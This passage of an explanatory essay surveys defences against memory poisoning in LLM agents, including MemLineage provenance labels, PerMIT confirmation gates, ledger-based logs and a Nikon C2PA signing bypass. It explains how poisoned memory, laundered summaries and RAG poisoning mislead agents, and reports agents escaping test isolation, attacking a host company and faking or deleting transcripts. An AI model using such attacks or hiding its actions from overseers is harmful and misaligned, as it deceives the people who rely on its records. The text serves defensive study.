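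Poison in memory lasts longer than ordinary prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Those instructions normally stop working when the session ends, because the next session starts without the material. A stored entry carries over to later sessions, where the agent often sees it without the page it came from. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents save subtler poison because it looks like valid facts, policies or past experiences, so defences should act when the agent writes to memory.

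OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named MemoryTrap. If a user approved the installation of one malicious software package, the attacker's text could end up in the agent's persistent memory. Claude Code loaded that memory into its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gives special weight, so the text could keep influencing the agent in other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic has since stopped putting user memories in the system prompt.

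In a test of ten undefended agents, *MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned memories shifted 55 to 67 percent of responses towards what the attacker wanted. The same agents got more than 90 percent of their tasks right when the memory was clean. Sanitising the memory helped but still left 27 percent of responses corrupted.

### A valid signature on a stranger's claim

Suppose the support agent from the first section searches the web for information about an outage. It finds a forum post claiming that the company refunds customers in full for any outage. The claim is false, and its author posted it for agents to find. The agent summarises what it read, saves the sentence "company policy: full refund for any outage", and signs the entry with its own key. Weeks later, another customer asks for a refund. In a new session, the agent retrieves the entry, confirms that the company's own agent signed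 it, and issues the refund.

The signature is correct because the agent did write that sentence, but in a later session the agent has no way to tell that the sentence came from a stranger on a forum. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) is named for this loss of origin.

Ciyan Ouyang and Rui Hou of the Chinese Academy of Sciences designed *MemLineage*, published in May 2026, for this case. It signs entries and also records what each one came from, then uses that record to decide what the agent may do.

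### The six modules

The first module defines what an entry contains. For the refund note, the record would look roughly like this:

| Field | Refund note |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number |
| Content | "Company policy: full refund for any outage" |
| Writer | The support agent |
| Hash of the source | Fingerprint of the forum post |
| Hash of the context | Fingerprint of the model's whole prompt at the time of writing |
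| Trust label | 3, meaning external |
| Parents and weights | The stored forum post, 0.9 |
| Time and nonce | The time of writing, and a random number used once |
| Signature | Covers every field above |

The second module gives each registered user, agent or tool its own Ed25519 signing key. The software discards any entry whose signature doesn't match a registered key. The signature covers the trust label as well as the text, so an entry fails verification if an intruder changes its label from 3 to 0 in the database.

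The third is a Merkle log. Deleting an entry adds a marker that names the entry and the reason for removing it. The original record stays in the log, and anyone can still prove that it was there.

The fourth module keeps a graph of which entries influenced which. Whenever the agent writes a new entry, the software adds a weighted link to it from each stored entry that was in the model's context at the time. A system that only signs entries doesn't keep such a graph.

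The fifth handles retrieval. It checks each entry's signature and place in the log, looks up its trust label, and passes the entry to the model between markers that show the label.

The sixth is a gate on sensitive actions, such as transferring money, sending data out, writing files and running code. Answering an ordinary question isn't sensitive, so the agent can still use what it read on the forum in a reply. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, the gate reads the labels directly instead of relying on the model to report which entries it used. The gate also has rules for the important details of each action. For a payment, a trusted bill or a fresh request from the user can authorise the recipient, but an item from an outside to-do list cannot.

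The operator decides what happens to an action that fails the gate's check. The gate can refuse it, ask the user, strip out the untrusted entries and let the agent try again, or replace the suspect detail with one from a trusted source. In the refund case, the gate would find that the proposed payment depends on an entry labeled 3 and stop it.

### How the label passes from entry to entry

Labels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), with 1 and 2 for derived entries that count as trusted and untrusted. A new entry takes the highest label among the parents that strongly influenced it:

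trust(*c*) = max over parents *p* of [*w*(*p*, *c*) > τ] × trust(*p*)

Here *w*(*p*, *c*) is the estimated influence of parent *p* on the new entry *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ is a threshold that the operator sets. The bracket equals 1 if *w*(*p*, *c*) exceeds τ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent had two entries in its context when it wrote the refund note: the forum post (label 3, weight 0.9) and the company's product guide (label 0, weight 0.8). Both weights are above τ = 0.3, so both links count, and the note gets the larger of the two labels, 3. Adding other trusted entries would not lower that label. If the forum post's weight had been only 0.2, its link would not have counted and the note would have been fully trusted.

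Ouyang and Hou prove a theorem they call Untrusted-Path Persistence. If an entry has a label of 2 or 3, and every link on a path leading from it exceeds the threshold, then the entry at the end of the path also has a label of at least 2. The proof goes one link at a time. When a link exceeds the threshold, the maximum that sets the next entry's label includes the parent's label, so the next entry's label can't be lower than the parent's. This holds across any number of sessions because the labels are stored inside the signed entries.

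The proof is simple, and the difficulty lies in its condition. Somebody has to estimate how much each parent influenced each new entry, and the paper offers three ways of doing it:

- The coarse method gives weight 1 to every entry that was in the context. It costs nothing and misses no entry that the software saw, but it overstates influence. An agent that browses all day could soon have external labels on most of its memory.
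- A second language model can act as a judge and score each parent's influence. This is more selective, at the price of an extra model call for every write. The judge also has to read the attacker's text, so the software passes that text as quoted data and tells the judge not to follow it.
- Software can add up how much attention the model paid to each parent while writing. This needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers don't give, and the paper leaves the test of it to later work.

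An entry with no link above the threshold gets label 0, so the rule treats a failure to detect outside influence as evidence that there was none. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge the danger and suggest that cautious operators reverse the default.

Network failures raise a similar problem. If the software can't reach the judge, it assigns a low weight, which the paper calls the safe choice. Under the formula, that weight is safe only if it is above the threshold. Otherwise the formula drops the link, and the external label is lost.

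### Losing the label after five summaries

Raising the threshold makes the system more permissive, because fewer links count. The effect grows with the number of steps. Suppose the agent summarizes the forum post, then summarizes that summary, and so on. If the judge scores the first link 0.9 and each later link 0.7 times the one before, the weight of link *k* is 0.9 × 0.7^(*k*−1), and the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.216.

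| Link | Weight | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Label passes | Label passes | Label passes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Label passes | Label passes | Label passes |
| 3 | 0.441 | Label passes | Label passes | Label lost |
| 4 | 0.309 | Label passes | Label passes | Already lost |
| 5 | 0.216 | Label passes | Label lost | Already lost |

At a threshold of 0.30, the first four summaries carry the external label. The fifth has no strong parent, so its label drops from 3 to 0, and the gate would let the agent use it to justify a refund. Anything the agent later derives from it would also start out trusted.

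The paper's results agree with this arithmetic for the chain lengths it tested (one, two, three and five links). Its recommended threshold of at most 0.10 for five-link chains is stricter than necessary. Anything below about 0.216 would work, and 0.10 is only the nearest safe value tested. One passage implies that only thresholds above 0.30 lose a five-link chain, but the results show that 0.30 does too. Another gives 0.30 as the limit that a single-link test would suggest. A single link of weight 0.9 survives any threshold below 0.9, so such a test would be even more misleading than the paper implies.

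Ouyang and Hou chose the 0.7 decay rather than measuring it on a real judge. A real judge might score a close paraphrase high at every step, which would make the label last much longer. It might also miss the connection at the first step. The coarse method avoids this problem because all its links have weight 1, so any threshold below 1 preserves the label over any distance.

### What the tests found

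The main evaluation tests three attacks against three levels of defence. In the attack modelled on AgentPoison, an outsider's entry sits in the memory under an unregistered key. In the one modelled on MemoryGraft, a false record of past experience enters through a permitted route and the agent signs it. In the third, the laundering case, the agent summarises outside text.

| Defence | Outsider's own entry | False experience under the agent's key | Agent's summary of outside text |
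|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and Merkle log | Stopped | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Full MemLineage | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Signatures stopped only the attack in which the wrong party had written the entry. In the other two attacks, the agent's signature was genuine, and adding the log did not stop them either.

These results come from a deterministic test in which scripts play the attacker and the agent, with no live language model. Each cell of the table is therefore one fixed outcome, and 1,000 repeat runs reproduced the results exactly. The full design also used the coarse method here, so the software didn't have to estimate anything. The table confirms that the rules work when the graph contains every link, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks would fool real agents.

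Some smaller tests did use live models. In one, an agent summarised an outside vendor document in its first session and saw only the summary in its second. With no defence, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model ever did, though with so few trials, chance could explain the result for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.2 ignored the planted action under every defence, so its results don't show whether MemLineage helps.

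The researchers also tested MemLineage on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office-style jobs while attackers plant instructions in the material. They ran six combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. When the model behaved normally, the attack succeeded in only one of the six without MemLineage, and signatures alone did no better. The researchers then deliberately made the agent vulnerable by having it treat workflow records in tool outputs as trusted instructions. With this change, the attack succeeded in all six cases with no defence or with signatures only, and in none with any version of MemLineage.

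When the gate only refused bad actions, the agent completed two of the user's six tasks, the same number as with no defence. It completed four when the gate replaced the attacker's payment details with trusted ones. The researchers took these from the benchmark's own answers, as a stand-in for an authenticated source such as the bank's invoice system. The banking test is good evidence for the gate, provided that something else supplies correct labels. Because AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, it provides little evidence of how well the graph tracks influence through an agent's notes.

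### A trusted source and a true claim

The labels record where a claim came from. Suppose the company refunds half the fee for an outage, but an employee misremembers the policy and tells the agent that it refunds all of it. User prompts count as trusted, so the entry gets label 0 and the gate lets the refund through. Now suppose the hosting provider's public status page correctly lists Monday's outage as six hours long, which is enough for the customer to qualify. Unless someone has registered that page as a trusted source, the gate will hold back a refund that relies on it.

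The misread email thread from the first section is an even clearer example, because the label depends on how the operator classes customer emails and not on the customer's actual plan. If the operator classes them as external, the note "this customer is on the enterprise plan" is labeled untrusted, and would get the same label if it were true. If the operator classes them as trusted, the false note passes.

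*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) measured this drawback in a small coding assistant that ranked claims by how much it trusted their sources. The ranking kept out a false web claim that the project had switched databases. But it also made the assistant reject a legitimate correction from a low-trust source and give a wrong answer, while an assistant without the ranking answered correctly. When the attacker sent the false claim through a trusted tool, the assistant accepted it every time unless the system traced the claim to its origin, as MemLineage tries to do. The setting was synthetic, so the result is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size.

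Unlike a signature on its own, a label can still be evidence about whether an entry is true. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of claims from trusted sources are correct, that only 70 percent of those from outside are, and that trusted sources supply 60 percent of all entries. Without labels, confidence in a random entry should be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85. A label showing a trusted source raises this to 0.95, and one showing an outside source lowers it to 0.70. But an operator would need to measure those accuracy rates, and they probably vary by subject. An employee may be very reliable about customers' names and quite unreliable about refund rules. The agent's own mistakes reduce confidence further. If it summarises correctly nine times in ten, and a wrong summary is always false, confidence in its note of a trusted source's claim falls to 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86.

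The source of an instruction matters much more than the source of a factual claim. "Pay this supplier" is neither true nor false, so the gate has to check whether someone with the authority to order a payment ordered it. MemLineage is well suited to that check. The refund note is harder because it is worded as a fact about company policy but works as an instruction to pay. An employee's word can authorise one refund, but it can't make a false claim about the policy true.

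MemLineage's security goals concern only who wrote an entry, what it descends from and which actions it may justify. Ouyang and Hou don't claim that it establishes truth. A model might still take a "trusted" label in its prompt as a sign that the content is correct, but their experiments don't measure this.

### Limits, and why the design may be worth having anyway

Most of the limits Ouyang and Hou state concern the links. The system can't recover a parent it never recorded, and their tests confirm that leaving out an untrusted parent, or pushing its weight below the threshold, lets an attack through. Stricter settings close these gaps in the scripted tests, but one of them refuses any sensitive action that rests on an entry with no recorded parents, which also blocks a user's own saved reminder to send an email. The design assumes that nobody has stolen a key, compromised the computer or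 tampered with the model itself, and it keeps the root of its log on a single machine. Nobody has yet tested it on a large scale against attackers who use live models to adapt to it.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) tested a defence in the style of MemLineage on eight models from six companies. The defence stopped every direct attack. When the attacker disguised the origin of the content, 47 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 68 percent with no defence. The disguise worked when the agent summarised the content or when a trusted tool repeated it, but planting several untrusted items that agreed with each other did not work.

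On three of the models, Louck also tried the cautious default of treating an entry as untrusted whenever the link was unclear. Attacks through summaries fell from 78 percent to zero, but so did the share of legitimate actions that went through when their origin was unclear. Attacks through a trusted tool stayed at 74 percent because the link did lead to a trusted source. Ouyang and Hou foresee this weakness and describe tool outputs as semi-trusted, although their four numbered labels include no such level.

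Louck tested MemLineage's approach against Louck's own rival design, and also wrote the version of MemLineage used in the test. That version relies on a judge that an attacker can mislead. The coarse method would probably hold up better against summaries, because it counts everything in the context.

In Louck's design, the software labels content by the channel it arrived through, and everything derived from untrusted content stays untrusted however the agent rewords it. An untrusted claim can lead to a sensitive action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. No attack on sensitive actions succeeded. This guarantee depends on the channels being labelled correctly, and false entries could still bias the agent's ordinary answers. Louck also removed parts of the design one at a time. Attacks succeeded as often without the labels as with no defence.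 Removing the tamper-evident log changed neither the attack success rate nor the agent's performance, and Louck describes the log as a tool for auditing only.

Signatures have a more direct role in MemLineage because the labels are part of the signed entry. Without signatures, anyone who could edit the database could mark the forum post as trusted. Checking a signed entry takes about 0.08 milliseconds, while a call to a language model takes hundreds or thousands of milliseconds.

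The main argument for the design is that the alternatives prevent more useful work. In the scripted tests, an agent that could not recall its memories was safe from all three attacks but failed all four harmless tasks, while MemLineage allowed all four. The researchers also tried 13 sensitive actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material. Under a rule that blocked an action whenever anything external was in view, none were completed. Checking each detail separately allowed nine to be completed and kept the attacker's values out of all 13.

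An operator can also set the gate to refer an action to a person when it finds an external label. In the refund case, an employee would see a request to refund a customer in full based on something the agent read on a forum. The label doesn't show whether the policy is real, but it gives the employee a reason to check before the money goes out.

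## Proposals for unalterable agent records and the claims made for them

In March 2026, *Clawed and Dangerous* reviewed 50 papers relevant to the security of open agent systems. It found research on attacks and benchmarks fairly mature but research on protecting persistent memory weak. It presents its design advice, including the signed memory entry described in the first section, as principles drawn from the literature, not as a validated system. Other papers propose fuller designs for records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Their designs use similar mechanisms, but the papers make very different claims about what those mechanisms achieve.

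### From a claim to "ground truth"

Wright (2025), in *On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents*, makes the boldest claims. Wright wants to stop agents from changing their stored beliefs without leaving a trace, and promises "structural truth" from agents that cannot hallucinate, fabricate or revise history. The paper presents a mathematical design but reports no implementation or experiment.

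Wright builds the core of an agent from a finite automaton, a machine that is in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules, and rejects neural networks for this role. An ordinary automaton keeps no record of how it reached its current state, but Wright's "Merkle automaton" logs every move with a hash of the old state, the input, the new state and the time. It also hashes the outputs of each step into a Merkle tree and puts the root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers hold and extend together.

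Each item of knowledge has four parts:

*K* = (*d*, *p*, H(*d* ‖ *p*), E(*d*))

Here *d* is the content, such as a sentence, and *p* is its provenance, meaning the source document, the time and the originator's signature. H(*d* ‖ *p*) is a hash of the two together, and E(*d*) is an encrypted copy of the content. The function VerifyFragment returns "true" if the hash belongs to a Merkle tree whose root is on the blockchain. The agent may state only what follows logically from items that pass this check.

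The enterprise-plan note from the first section would pass. Its content would be "this customer is on the enterprise plan", and its provenance would list the email thread, the Tuesday and the agent's key. If the ledger also held the rule that enterprise customers get a response within four hours, the agent could deduce that this customer gets one within four hours. The deduction is valid, but its conclusion is guaranteed to be true only if the premises are, and nobody checked whether the customer is on the enterprise plan.

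Wright moves from calling records unchangeable to calling them true within a single section. Wright first calls the content and its provenance together a "claim", and describes the hash as a commitment to that claim. Wright then requires the agent to reason from "provably committed facts", and by the end of the section calls the ledger "the epistemological ground truth". The only test that separates the claim from the fact is VerifyFragment, which checks whether something is in the ledger.

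Wright later defines truth as a provable, cryptographically grounded claim, which makes the enterprise-plan note true by definition. Wright also redefines hallucination as any output that fails a verification step. This definition excludes false statements that have a complete chain behind them, and it includes a correct statement about the customer's plan if nobody has committed the facts behind it to the ledger.

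Wright requires every entry to trace back to "axiomatic or empirical root nodes". Observations of the world enter the system as empirical roots, and the design does not test whether they are accurate. If two contradictory entries descend from the same root, Wright concludes that the root is corrupt or that the reasoning went wrong. The design therefore detects a false root only if something in the ledger contradicts it.

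The design's rules make such a contradiction hard to record. A new entry may not contradict any entry it descends from, and Wright treats a correction as a descendant of the entry it corrects. A correction can avoid the contradiction by adding a qualifier, such as "as of block 105432". That works when a customer has changed plans, but if the original note was false from the start, "as of today, she is on the standard plan" wrongly suggests that she used to be on the enterprise plan.

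Qualifying the original entry would work better. "On Tuesday, the support agent recorded that this customer is on the enterprise plan" is true and will stay true, and the ledger is good evidence for it. But the qualified entry doesn't justify the agent in promising a four-hour response.

Two of the narrower guarantees also fail as printed. The first concerns the certificate that links an agent's old signing key to its replacement. In Wright's formula, the new key signs this certificate and the verifier checks it against the new key. A stranger could therefore create a key, sign a certificate naming someone else's key as its predecessor, and pass the check, unless another control limits who can post certificates. Requiring the old key to sign as well would fix this. The second guarantee concerns the agent's answers. The text requires each answer to follow from a stored item, but the formula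 requires the stored item to follow from the answer. An answer that repeated a stored item and added a made-up claim would therefore satisfy the formula.

### The oracle problem

Wright calls the blockchain an "oracle of record". Blockchain developers normally use "oracle" for a service that brings outside facts onto the ledger, and they call the difficulty of trusting such a service the oracle problem. The computers that maintain a blockchain can check anything that depends only on the ledger and its rules, such as whether a signature matches its key or an account holds enough money for a payment, but they cannot check outside facts such as whether a flight landed late.

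Suppose an insurer's blockchain contract automatically pays travellers when their flight is more than two hours late. The contract relies on an oracle to report the landing time. If the report is wrong, thousands of computers will still confirm that the payment is due, because none of them has any other information about the flight, and the payment may be very hard to reverse. Developers reduce the risk by combining several oracles, or by making each oracle put down a deposit that it loses if caught submitting a false report. These measures work only to the extent that the oracles have independent sources and somebody can find out what really happened.

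An agent that writes to a ledger is an oracle in this sense. The computers holding the ledger can agree on the hash of the enterprise-plan note, but they never receive the customer's billing record. If they hold only the hash, they can't read the note either.

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, uses many of the same techniques as Wright but claims far less for them. The title refers to an aircraft's black box. Software captures an important event, such as a tool call or a human approval, converts it to a standard format, hashes it, anchors the hash on a blockchain and issues a certificate. An auditor can later hash the stored record again and compare the result with the anchored hash. Without the standard format, two systems that listed the same details in a different order would get different hashes for the same event.

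According to Brömme, a match shows that the record existed in exactly this form by a certain time, but does not by itself prove who wrote it, whether anyone authorised it, or whether its content is true. The weak point is the capture step, where a compromised logger could suppress what an agent sent and anchor a harmless substitute that would pass every later check. Brömme suggests keeping keys in secure hardware, dividing duties between people and monitoring the logger independently. Another option is a threshold signature, which several key holders must make together, but this helps little if one compromised environment controls all the key shares.

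A blockchain can show events in a misleading order because fees, batching and network delays affect when each entry reaches it. If a manager approves a payment at 10:00 and the agent makes it at 10:01, the ledger may show the payment first. To reconstruct events closely, Brömme recommends a gateway that numbers them and includes the hash of each one in the next before anchoring them. This establishes the order in which the gateway received the events, but doesn't prove that one caused another.

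### PerMIT and what a user's approval proves

In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about how an agent's memory can affect its actions. In their design, a protected model plans the work and uses the tools. All content from web pages, files or tool outputs goes into memory as untrusted, and the protected model sees only an opaque handle in its place. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory for relevant items.

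An untrusted item must pass a confirmation gate before the protected model can read it or use it in a sensitive action. The gate shows the user the item's exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and the user accepts or rejects the item. Text the user typed needs no confirmation.

The first theorem, Action Integrity, covers the values that an agent passes to a sensitive tool, such as the amount and the recipient of a payment. Each value must be either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user accepted for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs of the agent, ρ₁ and ρ₂:

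DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided. Beh is everything the protected model did. Both runs have the same starting point, typed inputs, random choices and schedule, but the untrusted content in memory can differ in any way. If the displays and decisions match, the agent behaves identically in both runs. An attacker who has planted something in memory therefore can't change what the agent does without changing something on the user's screen.

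The proof assistant Lean has checked both theorems for a single user, and they hold for runs of any length. They rest on four assumptions about the system and the user:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Labels follow the source | The software files a web page as text the user typed |
| Stored blocks never change | An intruder edits a value after it has been labelled |
| Displays are faithful | The gate shows one account number and passes on another |
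| Acceptance means that the user authorises this exact content for this tool | The user clicks "accept" without reading |

Hashes and signatures help mainly with the second assumption. Lean confirms that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but the operator has to make sure the assumptions hold.

A user can meet all four and still approve a falsehood. Suppose the gate shows an employee the exact text of the refund note from the previous section, "company policy: full refund for any outage", and its source, a forum post. The employee misremembers the policy, reads the note carefully and accepts it, and the agent pays the refund. Both theorems still hold. If the employee had typed the wrong policy, the gate would not have appeared. Jiang and colleagues write, "Trust denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness."

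Authorization is also broader than a user might expect. Once a user has accepted a value for a tool, the agent can use it with that tool again without asking, for any purpose, at any later date and with any other accepted values. Suppose an employee approves a payment of $1,200 to account A, and later one of $80 to account B. The agent could then send $1,200 to account B without asking, and Action Integrity would still hold. A value that was correct in March also stays authorized in September, even if it is no longer correct.

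The gate is still useful because it reduces many possible attacks to one visible decision, which the operator can give to a person, a language model or both. The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which one tool output plants an instruction that takes effect in a later session. No attacks succeeded when the agent's own model or a small language model handled the confirmation.

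PerMIT can also share memories between users. When enough different users have accepted an entry for a given tool, it becomes "community-confirmed", and later users can skip the gate. A qualifying rejection freezes the entry's promotion and sends the entry to a panel of the next eligible users who need it. Under stated assumptions, Jiang and colleagues prove that the risk of promoting a poisoned entry falls as the community grows, while the work per user does not increase.

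Agreement between users is better evidence of truth than a signature, provided they judge independently. If ten independent users each have a 20 percent chance of accepting a false entry, all ten will accept it about once in ten million cases. But if they all check the entry against the same outdated help page, their agreement is little better evidence than one user's judgment.

In one experiment, communities of up to 90 agents built shared knowledge bases with no people involved. None of the directly injected attacks reached the community-confirmed level, and new agents with access to the shared knowledge did significantly better on unseen telecom support tasks. That improvement is some evidence that the knowledge was correct, or at least useful, because it was measured outside the memory.

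### Signing how much a memory counts

MutMem, the memory engine from the first section, signs changes to the weight that governs how readily an agent retrieves each memory. The weight responds to feedback. Every outcome counts as +1 if the memory helped and −1 if it didn't, and each new outcome updates the weight *w*:

*j* = tanh(sum of all outcomes so far)

*w*′ = *w* × exp(0.2 × *j*), kept between 0.1 and 3.0

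The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. Old outcomes count as much as new ones.

Suppose the enterprise-plan note starts with a weight of 1.0. The agent uses it six times to promise fast responses, the customer is pleased each time, and the system counts six good outcomes. The weight rises to 1.16, 1.41, 1.72, 2.10 and 2.57, and then reaches the maximum of 3.0. MutMem's service signs each change correctly.

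Then the company discovers the mistake, and bad outcomes start to arrive. After the first, the sum is still +5, so *j* is positive and the weight stays at 3.0. The sixth brings the sum to zero, which also leaves the weight unchanged. The seventh is the first to lower it. Until then, the agent keeps retrieving a false note as readily as the system allows, even though an auditor could confirm that every change was authorised and followed the rule.

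Saidi does not claim otherwise. The weights track how useful a memory has been, and a false belief can please customers for a while.

MutMem also keeps a signed history of its judgements about whether memories are poisoned. When a memory appears to be poisoned, the system leaves the text in place and adds a label, such as "poison likely", with the confidence and signals behind it. Later evidence can change the label to "refuted" or "confirmed", and the earlier judgement stays on record. In Saidi's tests, 4 of 18,808 clean memories ended up with an adverse label. A signed history lets an operator find such mistakes, see what led to them and reverse them.

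The record-keeping is cheap. A signed change of weight took about 5 milliseconds and just under a kilobyte of storage.

### Which poisonings a signed embedding would stop

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* includes signed vector embeddings among its defences. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A retrieval database stores an embedding for every passage, and when given a question, the software looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. An attacker who controls which passages it finds can control much of the model's answer.

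Whether signing helps depends on how the poison gets in:

| Attack or error | Would signing the embeddings stop it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder alters stored embeddings so that the wrong passage comes up | Yes, because the signature no longer matches |
| An intruder adds a passage without having the key | Yes, if the software rejects unsigned entries |
| An intruder changes a passage but leaves its embedding alone | Only if the signature covers the passage too |
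| An intruder deletes the passage with the right answer | No, because detecting a deletion takes a log |
| An attacker publishes a false passage that the database's own software collects | No, because the software signs it |
| An honest author publishes a mistake | No, for the same reason |

Signing could therefore stop some attacks by intruders with access to the database, but it could not eliminate poisoning. PoisonedRAG, the attack that Saidi adapted to test MutMem, needs no break-in. The attacker publishes a passage that contains a false answer and is written to closely resemble a likely question. The software computes the passage's embedding correctly, and the embedding is close to the question's because of that resemblance. Such passages also passed MutMem's provenance check, as the first section described.

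*Trustworthy Agentic AI* combines signed embeddings with other defences, such as isolating the model that inspects untrusted text from the one that acts. Signed embeddings are reasonable protection against tampering when used as one layer among several.

### Dishonest issuers in a public log

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a general architecture for signed statements in public logs. An issuer signs a statement about a product, for example that a software package has passed a security review. A transparency service checks the signature, checks that the statement meets the service's registration rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone who later relies on the statement can check the receipt. By autumn 2025, the working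 group had sent a draft of the architecture to the IETF's steering group for approval as a standard.

The SCITT architecture acknowledges that transparency does not stop issuers from being dishonest, and aims instead to hold them accountable. If the company that reviewed the package lied, the service will still log the statement and issue a valid receipt, and somebody will still have to examine the package to discover the lie. But once the statement is logged, the company will find it hard to deny having made it, or to show its customers one version and an auditor another.

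### Questions that a log can answer

Some disputes are about what an agent said. Suppose the customer on the standard plan complains that the support agent promised her a four-hour response, and the company doubts it. A tamper-evident log of the agent's outgoing messages can settle whether the agent made that promise, as long as the logger captured them faithfully. If the log also covers the agent's memory, the company can use it to trace the promise back to the misread email thread.

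Brömme lists questions about human oversight that an auditor could answer from anchored records, such as whether a person approved an action before the agent carried it out, and whether the agent used the details that the person approved. A good log can show that the company followed its procedure, but the procedure may still be badly designed.

A record like this is most useful when agents might interfere with the evidence. Brömme's main example comes from 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got around their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents tried to fake, edit or delete transcripts. The investigators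 also reported a few successful demonstrations of faking tool-call records.

Anchoring would not have prevented any of this, as Brömme says, but it could have made it harder to rewrite messages the logger had already captured and anchored. It would not have helped with messages on an unlogged channel, or with a tool call that an agent faked before the logger recorded it.

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires covered organisations to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, generally, a final report within a month. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has set similar 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for manufacturers of digital products. A tamper-evident timeline can help an organisation show when it detected an incident and what evidence it had at each stage.

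Wright goes further and wants to use the log to determine liability. When a decision causes harm, an auditor checks that the agent reached its state by the recorded steps, that it used only knowledge from the ledger, and that its decision procedure followed the specification. If any check fails, liability passes to the operator. In the support case, all three checks could pass even though the company broke its promise to the customer. An auditor could trace exactly how the false note led to the promise, but the company would still have to decide whether to honour it, and a court might have to rule on whether it was binding.

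The keeper of a log can rewrite it, so Brömme places the anchor on a blockchain outside the operator's control. Only hashes are stored there, because the records may contain personal data or trade secrets. The operator still holds the records, and if it loses or deletes one, the hash proves that a record existed but doesn't show what it contained. A customer who expects a dispute should therefore keep her own copy of the promise.

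## Content Credentials and the Nikon Z6 III

Most designs for agent records have not been built, but some camera makers already sell products that sign a record as they make it. These signed records are called Content Credentials, and they follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021. According to C2PA's *News* page, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and TikTok have since joined its steering committee.

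In September 2025, a photographer showed that the Nikon Z6 III would sign pictures it had not taken. The camera failed at the capture step, where software first turns an event into a record. Brömme had identified this step as the weak point of agent logs.

### What a credential contains

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. Under version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a camera that supports the standard makes a credential in five steps:

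1. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as which camera took it. One of them has to list the actions performed on the file, for example "created".
2. It hashes the picture and stores the hash as another assertion, the hard binding.
3. It lists the assertions in a data structure called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key.
5. It embeds the whole bundle, called a manifest, in the image file.

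"Content Credential" is the everyday name for a manifest. When an editor crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest that lists the original picture as an "ingredient" and records whether the original's credential passed its checks.

Each signing key comes with a certificate from a certification authority, in the same format that websites use, because a signature means little if anyone could have made the key. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) also describes a conformance programme, which checks that cameras, editing software and validators follow the specification. The key's certificate records the security level the product met.

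C2PA started this list only recently. It froze an older, interim list on 1 January 2026 but still counts a picture as valid under the old rules if the signer's certificate was valid at the time.

A validator is a website or program that reads the credential and checks that the manifest is well-formed, that the signature and the hash match, and that the certificate leads back to an authority on the list. It then shows the assertions to the viewer, who decides whether to believe them. C2PA writes that credentials "do not provide value judgments" about whether provenance data is "true".

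The specification defines authenticity as a set of facts that anyone can verify cryptographically as free from tampering. This is close to Duranti's archival sense, in which an authentic record may still be wrong. Nikon aimed its Nikon Authenticity Service mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. A newspaper reader, however, would probably take an "authentic" photograph to be a picture of something that happened.

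### A pug in a cockpit

Nikon released the service on 27 August 2025 in firmware 2.00 for the Z6 III, the first Nikon camera to support it. The feature was technically in beta, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* noted, but any owner in a supported country could apply to use it. About a week later Adam Horshack, a photographer who also writes software, found a way to bypass it.

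The Z6 III has a multiple-exposure mode that blends two pictures into one. The first picture can be a raw file (unprocessed sensor data) already on the memory card. In Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, Horshack explained that the camera accepted any valid Z6 III raw file, including one from a different camera.

Horshack had two Z6 IIIs and had enabled credentials on only one. He made a graphic with the words "Hacked by Horshack", photographed it with the other camera, and moved the memory card to the signing camera. There he chose the graphic as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on. The blending mode he used keeps the brighter of the two values at each point, and nothing is darker than black:

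result = max(imported picture, black frame) = imported picture

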